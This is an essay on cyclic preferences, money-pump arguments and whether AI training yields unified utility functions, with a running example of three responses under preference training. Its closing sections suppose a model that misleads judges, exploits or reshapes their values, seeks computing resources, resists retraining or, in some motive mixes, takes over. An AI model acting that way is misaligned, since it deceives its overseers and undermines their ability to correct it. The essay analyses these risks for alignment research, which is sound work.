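The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested a rule he calls self-regulation. An agent should, where it can, avoid any option that might lead, through choices it would regard as rational, to a result it wouldn't have picked at the start. An agent that follows this rule declines A⁻ in the Upfront Money Pump, because it would never pick A⁻ when A was also available.

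Gustafsson replies with a pump that uses a swap after a draw. The agent has a lottery that gives A, B and C equal chances. Before the draw, it can pay one fee to keep the lottery and end the offers. If it doesn't pay, the exploiter waits for the draw and offers the response that beats the result, for two fees. The agent knows it would accept, so it is choosing between the lottery with one fee and the swapped lottery with two. It would have chosen neither at the outset, so self-regulation can't rule out either one, and the agent pays one fee for a lottery it already had.

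The same money pump works against the maximal lottery in the running example. If each fee is one added flaw, the original lottery with one flaw beats the swapped lottery with two flaws 51 percent of the time on independent draws. An agent that chooses the maximal lottery but can't stop itself from swapping will accept a worse response to be protected from its own later choice.

Gustafsson ranks the original lottery above the swapped one by comparing outcomes that have the same probability, A with a flawed A and so on. He notes that another attractive principle, which compares the lotteries event by event, favours the swap. An agent with cyclic preferences can't satisfy both principles, which he treats as a further argument against the cycle. A defender of the cycle could reject the event-by-event comparison and use only the independent-draw one, as the training objective in effect does. That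 would remove the contradiction, but the agent would still pay the fee.

### Can the agent keep to its plan?

A resolute agent avoids every pump described so far because it declines trades that depart from its plan. For example, if it plans to keep whatever it draws from the maximal lottery and it draws A, it will decline an offer to swap A for C. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea in the 1980s. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and argues that none successfully defends cyclic preferences.

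- The agent could keep A while still preferring C. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since its preferences are supposed to take in everything it cares about.
- It could change its preferences so that it now prefers A. He replies that if the agent has to give up the cycle to escape exploitation, then the argument against the cycle has succeeded.
- It could make itself unable to accept C. He answers that merely adopting a plan doesn't take away the ability to depart from it, and that a real restraint is an extra option, which may not be available or may cost too much.
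- It could have a second-order preference for keeping to its plans. He thinks any such preference belongs among the agent's overall preferences, which brings us to the next version.
- It could count "A, as planned" as a different outcome from "A". He sees no reason to care about a past plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it have gone.
- It could keep to the plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help, because the agent does prefer C.

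Defenders of the first version point out that an agent that keeps to the plan does better than it would have without one. Gustafsson accepts this as a good reason to adopt the plan, but not as a reason to follow it later, when the alternative is C rather than having no plan.

Much of this case depends on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Someone who believes that plans can bind later choices will reject the principle. In a related objection, the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the money pump relies on two standards of success, neither of which supports the entire argument. One judges each choice by the options still open, and the other judges the whole series by the options open at the start. Gustafsson replies that the two standards never conflict for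 an agent with ordinary utilities, so their conflict for an agent with cyclic preferences is evidence against those preferences. This reply is persuasive only if we think a rational agent must meet both standards, and defenders of resolute choice deny that.

His objections to restraint are also less serious for an actual AI system than for his theory. They show that the agent can't restrain itself in some possible situations, and one such situation is enough for his theory. But a model that sends each response as soon as it samples it leaves no time for a swap. Restraint then requires almost nothing of the model, and whether it is exploitable in practice depends on whether anyone can make it reconsider.

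### When the comparison is the point

Bar-Hillel and Margalit defend some cyclic choices without appealing to plans. They borrow an example from the statistician Colin Blyth, in which runner A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A bettor who wins a fixed prize for picking the winner should therefore choose cyclically, backing A against B, B against C, and C against A.

The usual money pump doesn't work on this bettor. If the race is between A and B, an offer to switch the bet from A to C is worthless, because C isn't running. The bettor might pay to change the race itself. In the running example, backing C against A wins 60 percent of the time, backing B against C wins 70 percent, and backing A against B wins 90 percent. The bettor could pay to move from the first race to the second and then to the third, but would stop there because no race offers better odds.

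A model whose goal is to win the comparison actually taking place is in the same position as this bettor. If it has drawn A, changing to C helps only if the rival's response is likely to be A. Against a separate draw from the maximal lottery, C does no better than A, so the model has no reason to pay for the switch. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that ordering options by their chance of winning, as the fixed-opponent score does, is transitive as long as the competition stays the same. Their defence therefore covers an agent whose choices look cyclic because its opponents change, but not one that prefers C to A whatever the opponent.

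Bar-Hillel and Margalit also discuss an objection from John Pratt's 1972 comment on Blyth's examples. Pratt argued that if choosing the option most likely to beat the rejected one leads to cycles, we should give up that aim and keep transitivity. Bar-Hillel and Margalit reply that people may pursue any aim they like, but admit that this one is often strange. Most people would rather eat a delicious pie that isn't the best on the tray than a horrible one that is. They suggest asking whether the experience of having an option depends on what one gave up to get it. For someone reading a single answer from a language model, it mostly doesn't, because what matters is how good the answer is. But the game-theoretic objective measures how good an answer is only by the comparisons it wins.

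Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether cyclic preferences can be rational. In 1988 Fishburn described his own rejection of transitivity as a minority position. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022), Baumann argues that some intransitive preferences are rational because choice is essentially comparative, but concedes that they can lead to hard choices.

### What would a reflective agent change itself into?

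If the agent can rewrite its own preferences and foresees the trouble the cycle might cause, it can judge the possible changes only by its present preferences. It could keep the cycle but commit to carrying out the maximal lottery, adopt the fixed-opponent score as its goal, or adopt a transitive ranking, either chosen or drawn at random.

None of the resulting agents would pay for swaps after a draw, so the table compares them by win rates instead. The middle column gives the win rate of the strongest rival when A, B and C are all available. The last column gives the new agent's win rate against the present agent's choice when only two responses are available and each pair is equally common.

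| Change | Strongest rival, full menu | Win rate against present choices, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the maximal lottery | 50% | 50% |
| Adopt the score against the maximal lottery, breaking ties evenly | 60% (A) | 38% |
| Adopt the ranking A, C, B | 60% (C) | 40% |
| Adopt the ranking A, B, C | 60% (C) | 47% |
| Draw a favourite with the lottery's probabilities and keep it | 50% before the draw | 43% |

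Committing to the lottery does best. No rival beats it on the full menu, and when offered only a pair, it still chooses the response the agent now prefers. This agent has no single utility function, because its preferences remain cyclic and it has gained only the ability to carry out a plan.

The fixed-opponent score does worst on pairs because it gives all three responses the same score. An agent that adopted this score as its goal would become indifferent between A and B, although it now strongly prefers A. Under a different tie-breaking rule, it might even settle on B. A score against an opponent that gives the three responses equally often would avoid the ties, but adopting it would mean adopting the ranking A, C, B.

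If the agent adopts a ranking, its present preferences favour A, B, C, which reverses only the preference for C over A, the narrowest of the three. A reward model trained on evenly sampled comparisons would learn the order A, C, B, which also reverses the preference for B over C. When only pairs are on offer, each ranking's losses add up over the pairs, so the agent's comparisons between rankings contain no cycle, and A, B, C beats every other ranking.

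An agent that adopts the ranking A, B, C loses only about 3.3 percentage points per choice. If it mostly chose between pairs, and committing to a plan were impossible or led to a larger loss, it would do better to adopt this ranking. The case for a single scale therefore depends on which menus the agent expects and how much it loses by keeping to a plan. The agent's present preferences are less decisive on the full menu, where it has no direct preference between committing to the maximal lottery and always answering A. However, it prefers always answering C to always answering A, while it prefers no alternative to the lottery.

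The agent could also choose its ranking at random, adopting A, B, C with probability 2/7, B, C, A with probability 1/7, and C, A, B with probability 4/7. Before the draw, no other plan beats this one when all three options are available. Afterwards, the agent has a transitive ranking and no wish to change it. Reflection would have given it a single scale, but a randomly selected one, so two copies of the same agent could reason in the same way and end up with different goals.

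If a cyclic agent chooses by comparing two options at a time, the order of the comparisons can also decide the result. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that whoever sets that order can control the choice. Suppose the agent first considers whether to become one that always answers A or one that always answers C, and rejects A. It then compares C with B, and turns itself into an agent that always answers B. Its strongest preference was for A over B, but it no longer has its original preferences and won't undo the change. It makes this mistake only once, unlike someone who keeps trading contracts.

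The agent may value something besides winning. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that people who train themselves to care less about regret or competition may get more of the tangible things they want. Likewise, a model that had also learned to care how useful its answers are could rank them by usefulness and stop comparing them in pairs. That single scale would come from its concern for usefulness, which it would need to have before it reflected.

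## What follows for the claim that training produces unified utility functions?

An agent that can commit to a plan could reflect on a preference cycle and decide to keep it. Many writers on AI risk nevertheless expect capable systems to end up with a single utility function that governs everything they do. Some argue that training selects for such systems. Others argue that agents without a utility function harm their own interests, and that training or the agents themselves will correct this.

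### The argument from selection

Reinforcement learning strengthens the parts of a network that lead to high reward. If the reward measures one quantity, the systems that do best should be those that pursue that quantity. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* gives a strong version of this argument. A model trained on a narrow range of tasks can do well by pursuing a stand-in for the objective, such as length if judges like long answers. But across a wide enough range, every stand-in fails on some tasks, so only an agent that pursues the objective itself does well on all of them.

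*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) reaches a less definite conclusion. It treats a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the model does, and asks which patterns lead to behaviour that causes training to strengthen them. Several kinds of motivation can do this equally well. A model might want reward itself, or something closely tied to it. It might have an unrelated long-term goal and seek high reward so that developers deploy it with that goal intact. Or it might have a "kludge" of separate motives, each of which works in some training tasks. For example, a coding model that earns reward from passing tests and from a reward model's score could have one motive for each.

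These models could behave almost identically in training but very differently afterwards. Kludges have a disadvantage on new tasks, where a model may lack a suitable habit but still know what would earn reward. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few separate motives may be enough. The outcome also depends on what the model learned in pretraining and on which motives are simplest for a network to represent. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges an important omission: a model's motives may change when it reflects on them.

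### The argument from coherence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the coherence argument to AI researchers in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He said that any agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility can lose resources without getting anything it values in return. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he predicted that AI systems would correct this fault themselves by studying their own design, writing down their utility functions, and treating every irrationality as an opportunity for improvement.

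Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), bases the argument on dominated strategies, which are strategies that do strictly worse than another available one. In one of his examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade. No fixed exchange rate fits her trades, because she gave four apples for each orange and later traded oranges away for two or three apples each. When no exchange rate fits, some other series of trades would have left the agent with more of one fruit and no less of any other.

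Yudkowsky acknowledges that someone with cyclic preferences among three pizza toppings could escape the cycle by adopting any of the six possible rankings, and that the argument gives no reason to choose one over another. Nor does it show that the agent represents a utility internally. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that humans might be unable to spot the remaining lapses in a very capable system.

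### What the critics dispute

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion is empty. Any policy maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to each action the policy would take and 0 to every other action. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes such a function, and nobody can exploit the robot either. The earlier formula r(y) = τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is empty in the same way, because it makes any policy optimal for some reward. Shah agrees that people may well build AI systems with goals, but that is a prediction about people and doesn't follow from the theorems.

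Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in 2019 that coherence isn't well defined for behaviour over time. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern hypothetical choices at a single moment, whereas an observer sees one sequence of actions. If the outcomes that matter are momentary states of the world, someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco is incoherent. But that definition also excludes sensible goals, such as writing a book that someone will read every year for a thousand years, because no single moment shows whether the author succeeded. If the outcomes are entire histories, the author's goal is allowed, but any sequence of actions counts as coherent, including the traveller's round trip.

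The same problem arises for the cycle in the running example. If an outcome is just a response, no score explains why an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If an outcome is a response together with the rejected alternative, one score explains all three choices. That score is the chosen response's probability of beating the rejected one, which is 0.9 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C, and 0.6 for C over A. The opposite choices score 0.1, 0.3, and 0.4. Described this way, the agent has the single aim of winning comparisons.

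In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the claim that a theorem shows that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. He goes through the results that people usually cite, including the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the complete class theorem that began with Wald's work, and finds that none of them shows this.

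His own counterexample concerns Completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still has none when the Paris job pays slightly less. It might swap Paris for Rome, and then Rome for the lower-paid Paris job. It can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Since it has no preference between Rome and the lower-paid Paris job, staying in Rome doesn't go against any of its preferences.

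Gustafsson replied that this is a form of resolute choice, and that an agent choosing between Rome and the lower-paid job has no reason to care what it could have had earlier. Thornley answered that he was discussing what advanced AI systems will do, not what is rational. His answer is a good one if the aim is to predict behaviour, because an agent that follows the rule avoids the loss whether or not following it is rational.

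However, Thornley's rule defends cycles in an agent's preferences less well than it defends gaps. In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent holding A is offered A⁻ (A with a small flaw), then B, then C. After turning down A⁻, it can't take B, which loses to A⁻, and after turning down B, it can't take C, which loses to B. It therefore keeps A and avoids ending up with A⁻, but it has to refuse C even though it prefers C to A. Over a longer series of offers, it could turn down A, B and C, and the rule would forbid all three because each loses to another.

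### Defenders restrict what counts as an outcome

Shah's twitching robot example depends on a utility function that can value anything, including the twitches themselves. *A simple toy coherence theorem* instead considers an agent that acts over several steps but values only the final state. Coherence then rules out some policies. For example, an agent that could reach either X or Y from two different starting points can't strictly prefer X and yet steer toward Y from one of them. If the agent can also value the steps along the way, any policy is again optimal for some utility function.

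Another repair is to group together histories that no training process would distinguish. Training might reward a robot for moving, but it wouldn't reward one random sequence of twitches over another. A utility function defined on these broader groups can't single out one such sequence, so Shah's construction fails. This repair needs the extra premise that training makes the agent care about outcomes grouped this way. That premise is plausible for systems that developers reward for results, but it isn't a theorem about rational choice.

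Katja Grace, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021), treats coherence as a pressure on agents, but doesn't claim to prove that every agent has a goal. She accepts that behaviour that looks wasteful may be exactly what an agent wants. For example, a traveller who buys a return flight ends up back home with less money, but doesn't mind being "money pumped" in this way.

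More recent work has moved the debate toward what developers are likely to build. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) accepts that useful AI systems may be hard to exploit, but points out that a utility function can include constraints on conduct. For example, a trading system could make the trade a profit-maximizer would make if that trade is legal, and otherwise make no trade. This system would maximize a utility function and never knowingly break the law.

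That leaves the practical questions of whether unconstrained agents are easier to train or more competitive, and whether they will emerge once AI systems do AI research. Results are often easier to grade than conduct, which favours unconstrained agents. The same essay suggests that developers could train an unconstrained agent and then train a second one to imitate it except where it breaks the rules, at roughly twice the cost. This wouldn't help if the first agent were already dangerous enough to stop the developers. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales also favours using several models of advanced AI. He thinks it is sometimes more important to work out what goals, if any, a system is likely to develop than to formalize how it makes decisions.

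### Selection against a moving opponent

The selection argument assumes that training rewards a single quantity. For the game-theoretic objective, this is true of each update but not of training as a whole, because a response's reward changes with the opponent. In self-play on the running example, no ranking of the three responses is right throughout training. Training may strengthen a preference for A over C for a while and then weaken it as B becomes rarer.

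Winning, however, earns reward throughout training. If varied tasks select for agents that pursue the objective itself, varied opponents might do the same. Always favoring A could be enough to maximize a frozen reward, but no fixed favorite does well against every opponent when preferences are cyclic. Game-theoretic training could therefore make a model less likely to have a fixed ranking of responses and more likely to want to win.

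This effect may not be strong. On any prompt with a Condorcet winner, a habit of giving that response is enough. On other prompts, a suitable mix of habits would work as well as reasoning about an opponent that the policy never observes.

Even a fixed reward learned from comparisons isn't a unified utility function, because judges compare answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged, so the Bradley–Terry win probabilities and the best policy for each prompt don't change either. The comparisons therefore can't determine whether the model should prefer receiving one prompt to receiving another. In self-play, the average reward before the KL penalty is zero on every prompt, so receiving an easy prompt brings no advantage.

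A goal about the wider world would have to settle such questions, since a model with that goal might try to influence what people ask it. Training on whole conversations comes closer to supplying this information, because the model's early replies affect the user's later messages and a judge compares the results.

### Avoiding domination without a ranking

A premise of the coherence argument is that pressure against dominated strategies pushes agents toward a utility function. In the preference game, the undominated policies (admissible, in the terms of Wald's theorem) include the maximal lottery and every other mix of A, B and C, even the policy that always answers B.

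Suppose we add a fourth response, D, which is gibberish and loses to each of the others 95 percent of the time.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A does better than D against all four, so any policy that sometimes gives D would improve by giving A instead. Pressure against domination therefore removes only D. It doesn't rank A, B and C, or even select the maximal lottery. The training objective selects that lottery by the stricter test of worst-case win rate.

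Alice's trades were a clear mistake because more fruit is always better. The three responses have no such common measure, because only the judges' comparisons determine which is better, and those are cyclic. Grouping outcomes by what training can distinguish doesn't give the agent a reason to rank the responses either, because A, B and C all earn the same reward at the maximal lottery.

Training can still penalize an agent for acting on cyclic preferences. Suppose a model revises its draft from A to C, then to B, and finally to A⁻, and the judge sees only the final version. A⁻ wins one percentage point less often than A against every rival, so training discourages the sequence. Yudkowsky noted that any ranking of the responses would prevent the loss, but the model could also avoid it by learning to stop revising, without changing which response it prefers in each pair.

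A model that couldn't keep to a plan and often had opportunities to swap would be under pressure to form a ranking, for the reasons given in the money-pump debate. The game-theoretic objective doesn't create those conditions by itself.

### What defenders can still say

Defenders of the selection and coherence arguments can accept this and reply that cycles may rarely matter. If most prompts have a Condorcet winner, the game-theoretic objective usually trains a model to give the winning response, as a well-chosen reward would. The pooled votes on LMArena had a single winner, but nobody has established how often individual prompts have one.

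Preference training is also only part of fine-tuning. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training that most of the other stages have some notion of a correct answer, such as a solution to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. Developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. But they also create some preference data from such checks, by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. These comparisons can't form a cycle, because a correct answer never loses to an incorrect one.

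A modest scalar reward can also remove a cycle from the policy. In the running example, suppose developers add a bonus to the win probability of any response that passes a test. If only A passes, any bonus above 0.10 makes A the only equilibrium answer, because it outweighs C's advantage over A. If only C passes, the bonus must exceed 0.20, and if only B passes, it must exceed 0.40. If all three pass, they receive the same bonus and the cycle is unaffected. Test-based rewards are therefore most likely to remove cycles among answers of different quality and to leave cycles among equally correct answers that differ in style or emphasis.

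A model also needn't learn the same structure as its training objective. Because a ranking is usually much simpler to describe than a full set of cyclic margins, a network biased towards simple solutions might learn only the ranking, even if it would earn less reward. This possibility also weakens the selection argument, because by the same reasoning a model trained on a fixed reward could end up with several unrelated motives.

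Lambert gives another reason not to infer too much from a scalar reward. He thinks essentially none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions hold in RLHF, because people's preferences drift, depend on how questions are framed, and can be intransitive when the choices are complex. A reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone and much else into one number for the optimizer to maximize, but that doesn't show that the people who supplied the data, or the model trained on it, have a single scale of value.

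### The danger of wanting to win

A model with no ranking of responses could still be dangerous if its goal were to win comparisons. A win counts even when the judge is mistaken, so training may reward a response that misleads the judge. Suppose we add a misleading response M to the running example, and it beats each of A, B and C 55 percent of the time because some judges miss a false claim. M is now the Condorcet winner, so the game-theoretic objective always selects it, even though its advantage is small. A reward model trained on evenly sampled comparisons would still rank A first, because A's average win rate against the others is 58 percent and M's is 55 percent, so the score-based policy avoids M.

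The reverse can also happen. Suppose an honest response beats a misleading one 55 percent of the time and a weak one 80 percent, while the misleading response beats the weak one 99 percent. The game-theoretic objective always selects the honest response. But if weak responses make up 80 percent of the comparison data and the other two make up 10 percent each, the misleading response wins about 89 percent of its comparisons on average and the honest one about 75 percent. The reward model would then score the misleading response higher. Neither objective is safer in general, because both depend on judges who can recognize a misleading answer.

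This risk could grow if the model's influence extended beyond a single response. A model that wanted to win might try to gain the judge's trust, learn the judge's weaknesses, or change what the judge values. It could do these things without ranking answers consistently, but it would have to know something about the judge and care about the comparison. Good performance in training doesn't by itself show that the model does either.

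### Would a cycle limit what an agent pursues?

Much of the worry about utility maximizers concerns agents that keep gathering resources because more resources always raise the expected value of their goal. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* describes the feared agent as one that has no side constraints, has unlimited scope and always wants more resources. An agent with cyclic preferences over final outcomes might be less single-minded, because it has no best outcome to steer toward and might abandon one long project for another before finishing either. An agent with several competing motives might have some that weigh against any extreme plan. These are reasons to think such agents would be less effective at reshaping the world toward one end.

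But an agent whose preferences among ends form a cycle can still rank means consistently. Suppose extra computing time would raise the probability that each of A, B and C beats any unimproved response by one percentage point. An agent that used the time and then played the maximal lottery would win 51 percent of the time against every mix of the original responses. It therefore has a reason to want the computing time even though it can't rank A, B and C. Money, access to the judge or freedom from interruption might be useful in the same way, so the agent could seek resources without having a scalar goal.

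A cyclic agent might also resist attempts to change its preferences. Omohundro expected AI systems to represent their utility functions explicitly, and others have argued that such systems would then protect those functions from modification. A cyclic agent has no utility function to protect, but it can compare its present choices with those it would make after a change. In the earlier comparison of possible changes, an agent that adopted a ranking won less than half the time against the present agent's pairwise choices. The agent's present preferences therefore give it a reason to avoid being retrained to follow a ranking. It would have less reason to resist a change that left its pairwise choices intact, such as learning to carry out a plan.

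The content and scope of a system's motives matter more to safety than whether they fit on one scale. Having several motives doesn't make a system safe. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that some kludges of motives would lead a model to take over the world if it had the chance, while others might lead to behaviour much like that seen in training. A system with a single score can also be narrow. A chess program, for example, may maximize its chance of winning while considering only legal moves.

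A cycle would also make some safety tests harder to interpret. Suppose B is a harmful action, and a tester finds that a model always chooses A when offered A or B. If the model maximizes a fixed score, it must rank A above B, so it won't choose B when C is also available. If it follows the maximal lottery, it will choose B one time in seven once C is available. Testers who couldn't rule out cyclic preferences would have to repeat the test with the wider range of actions the model would have in use.
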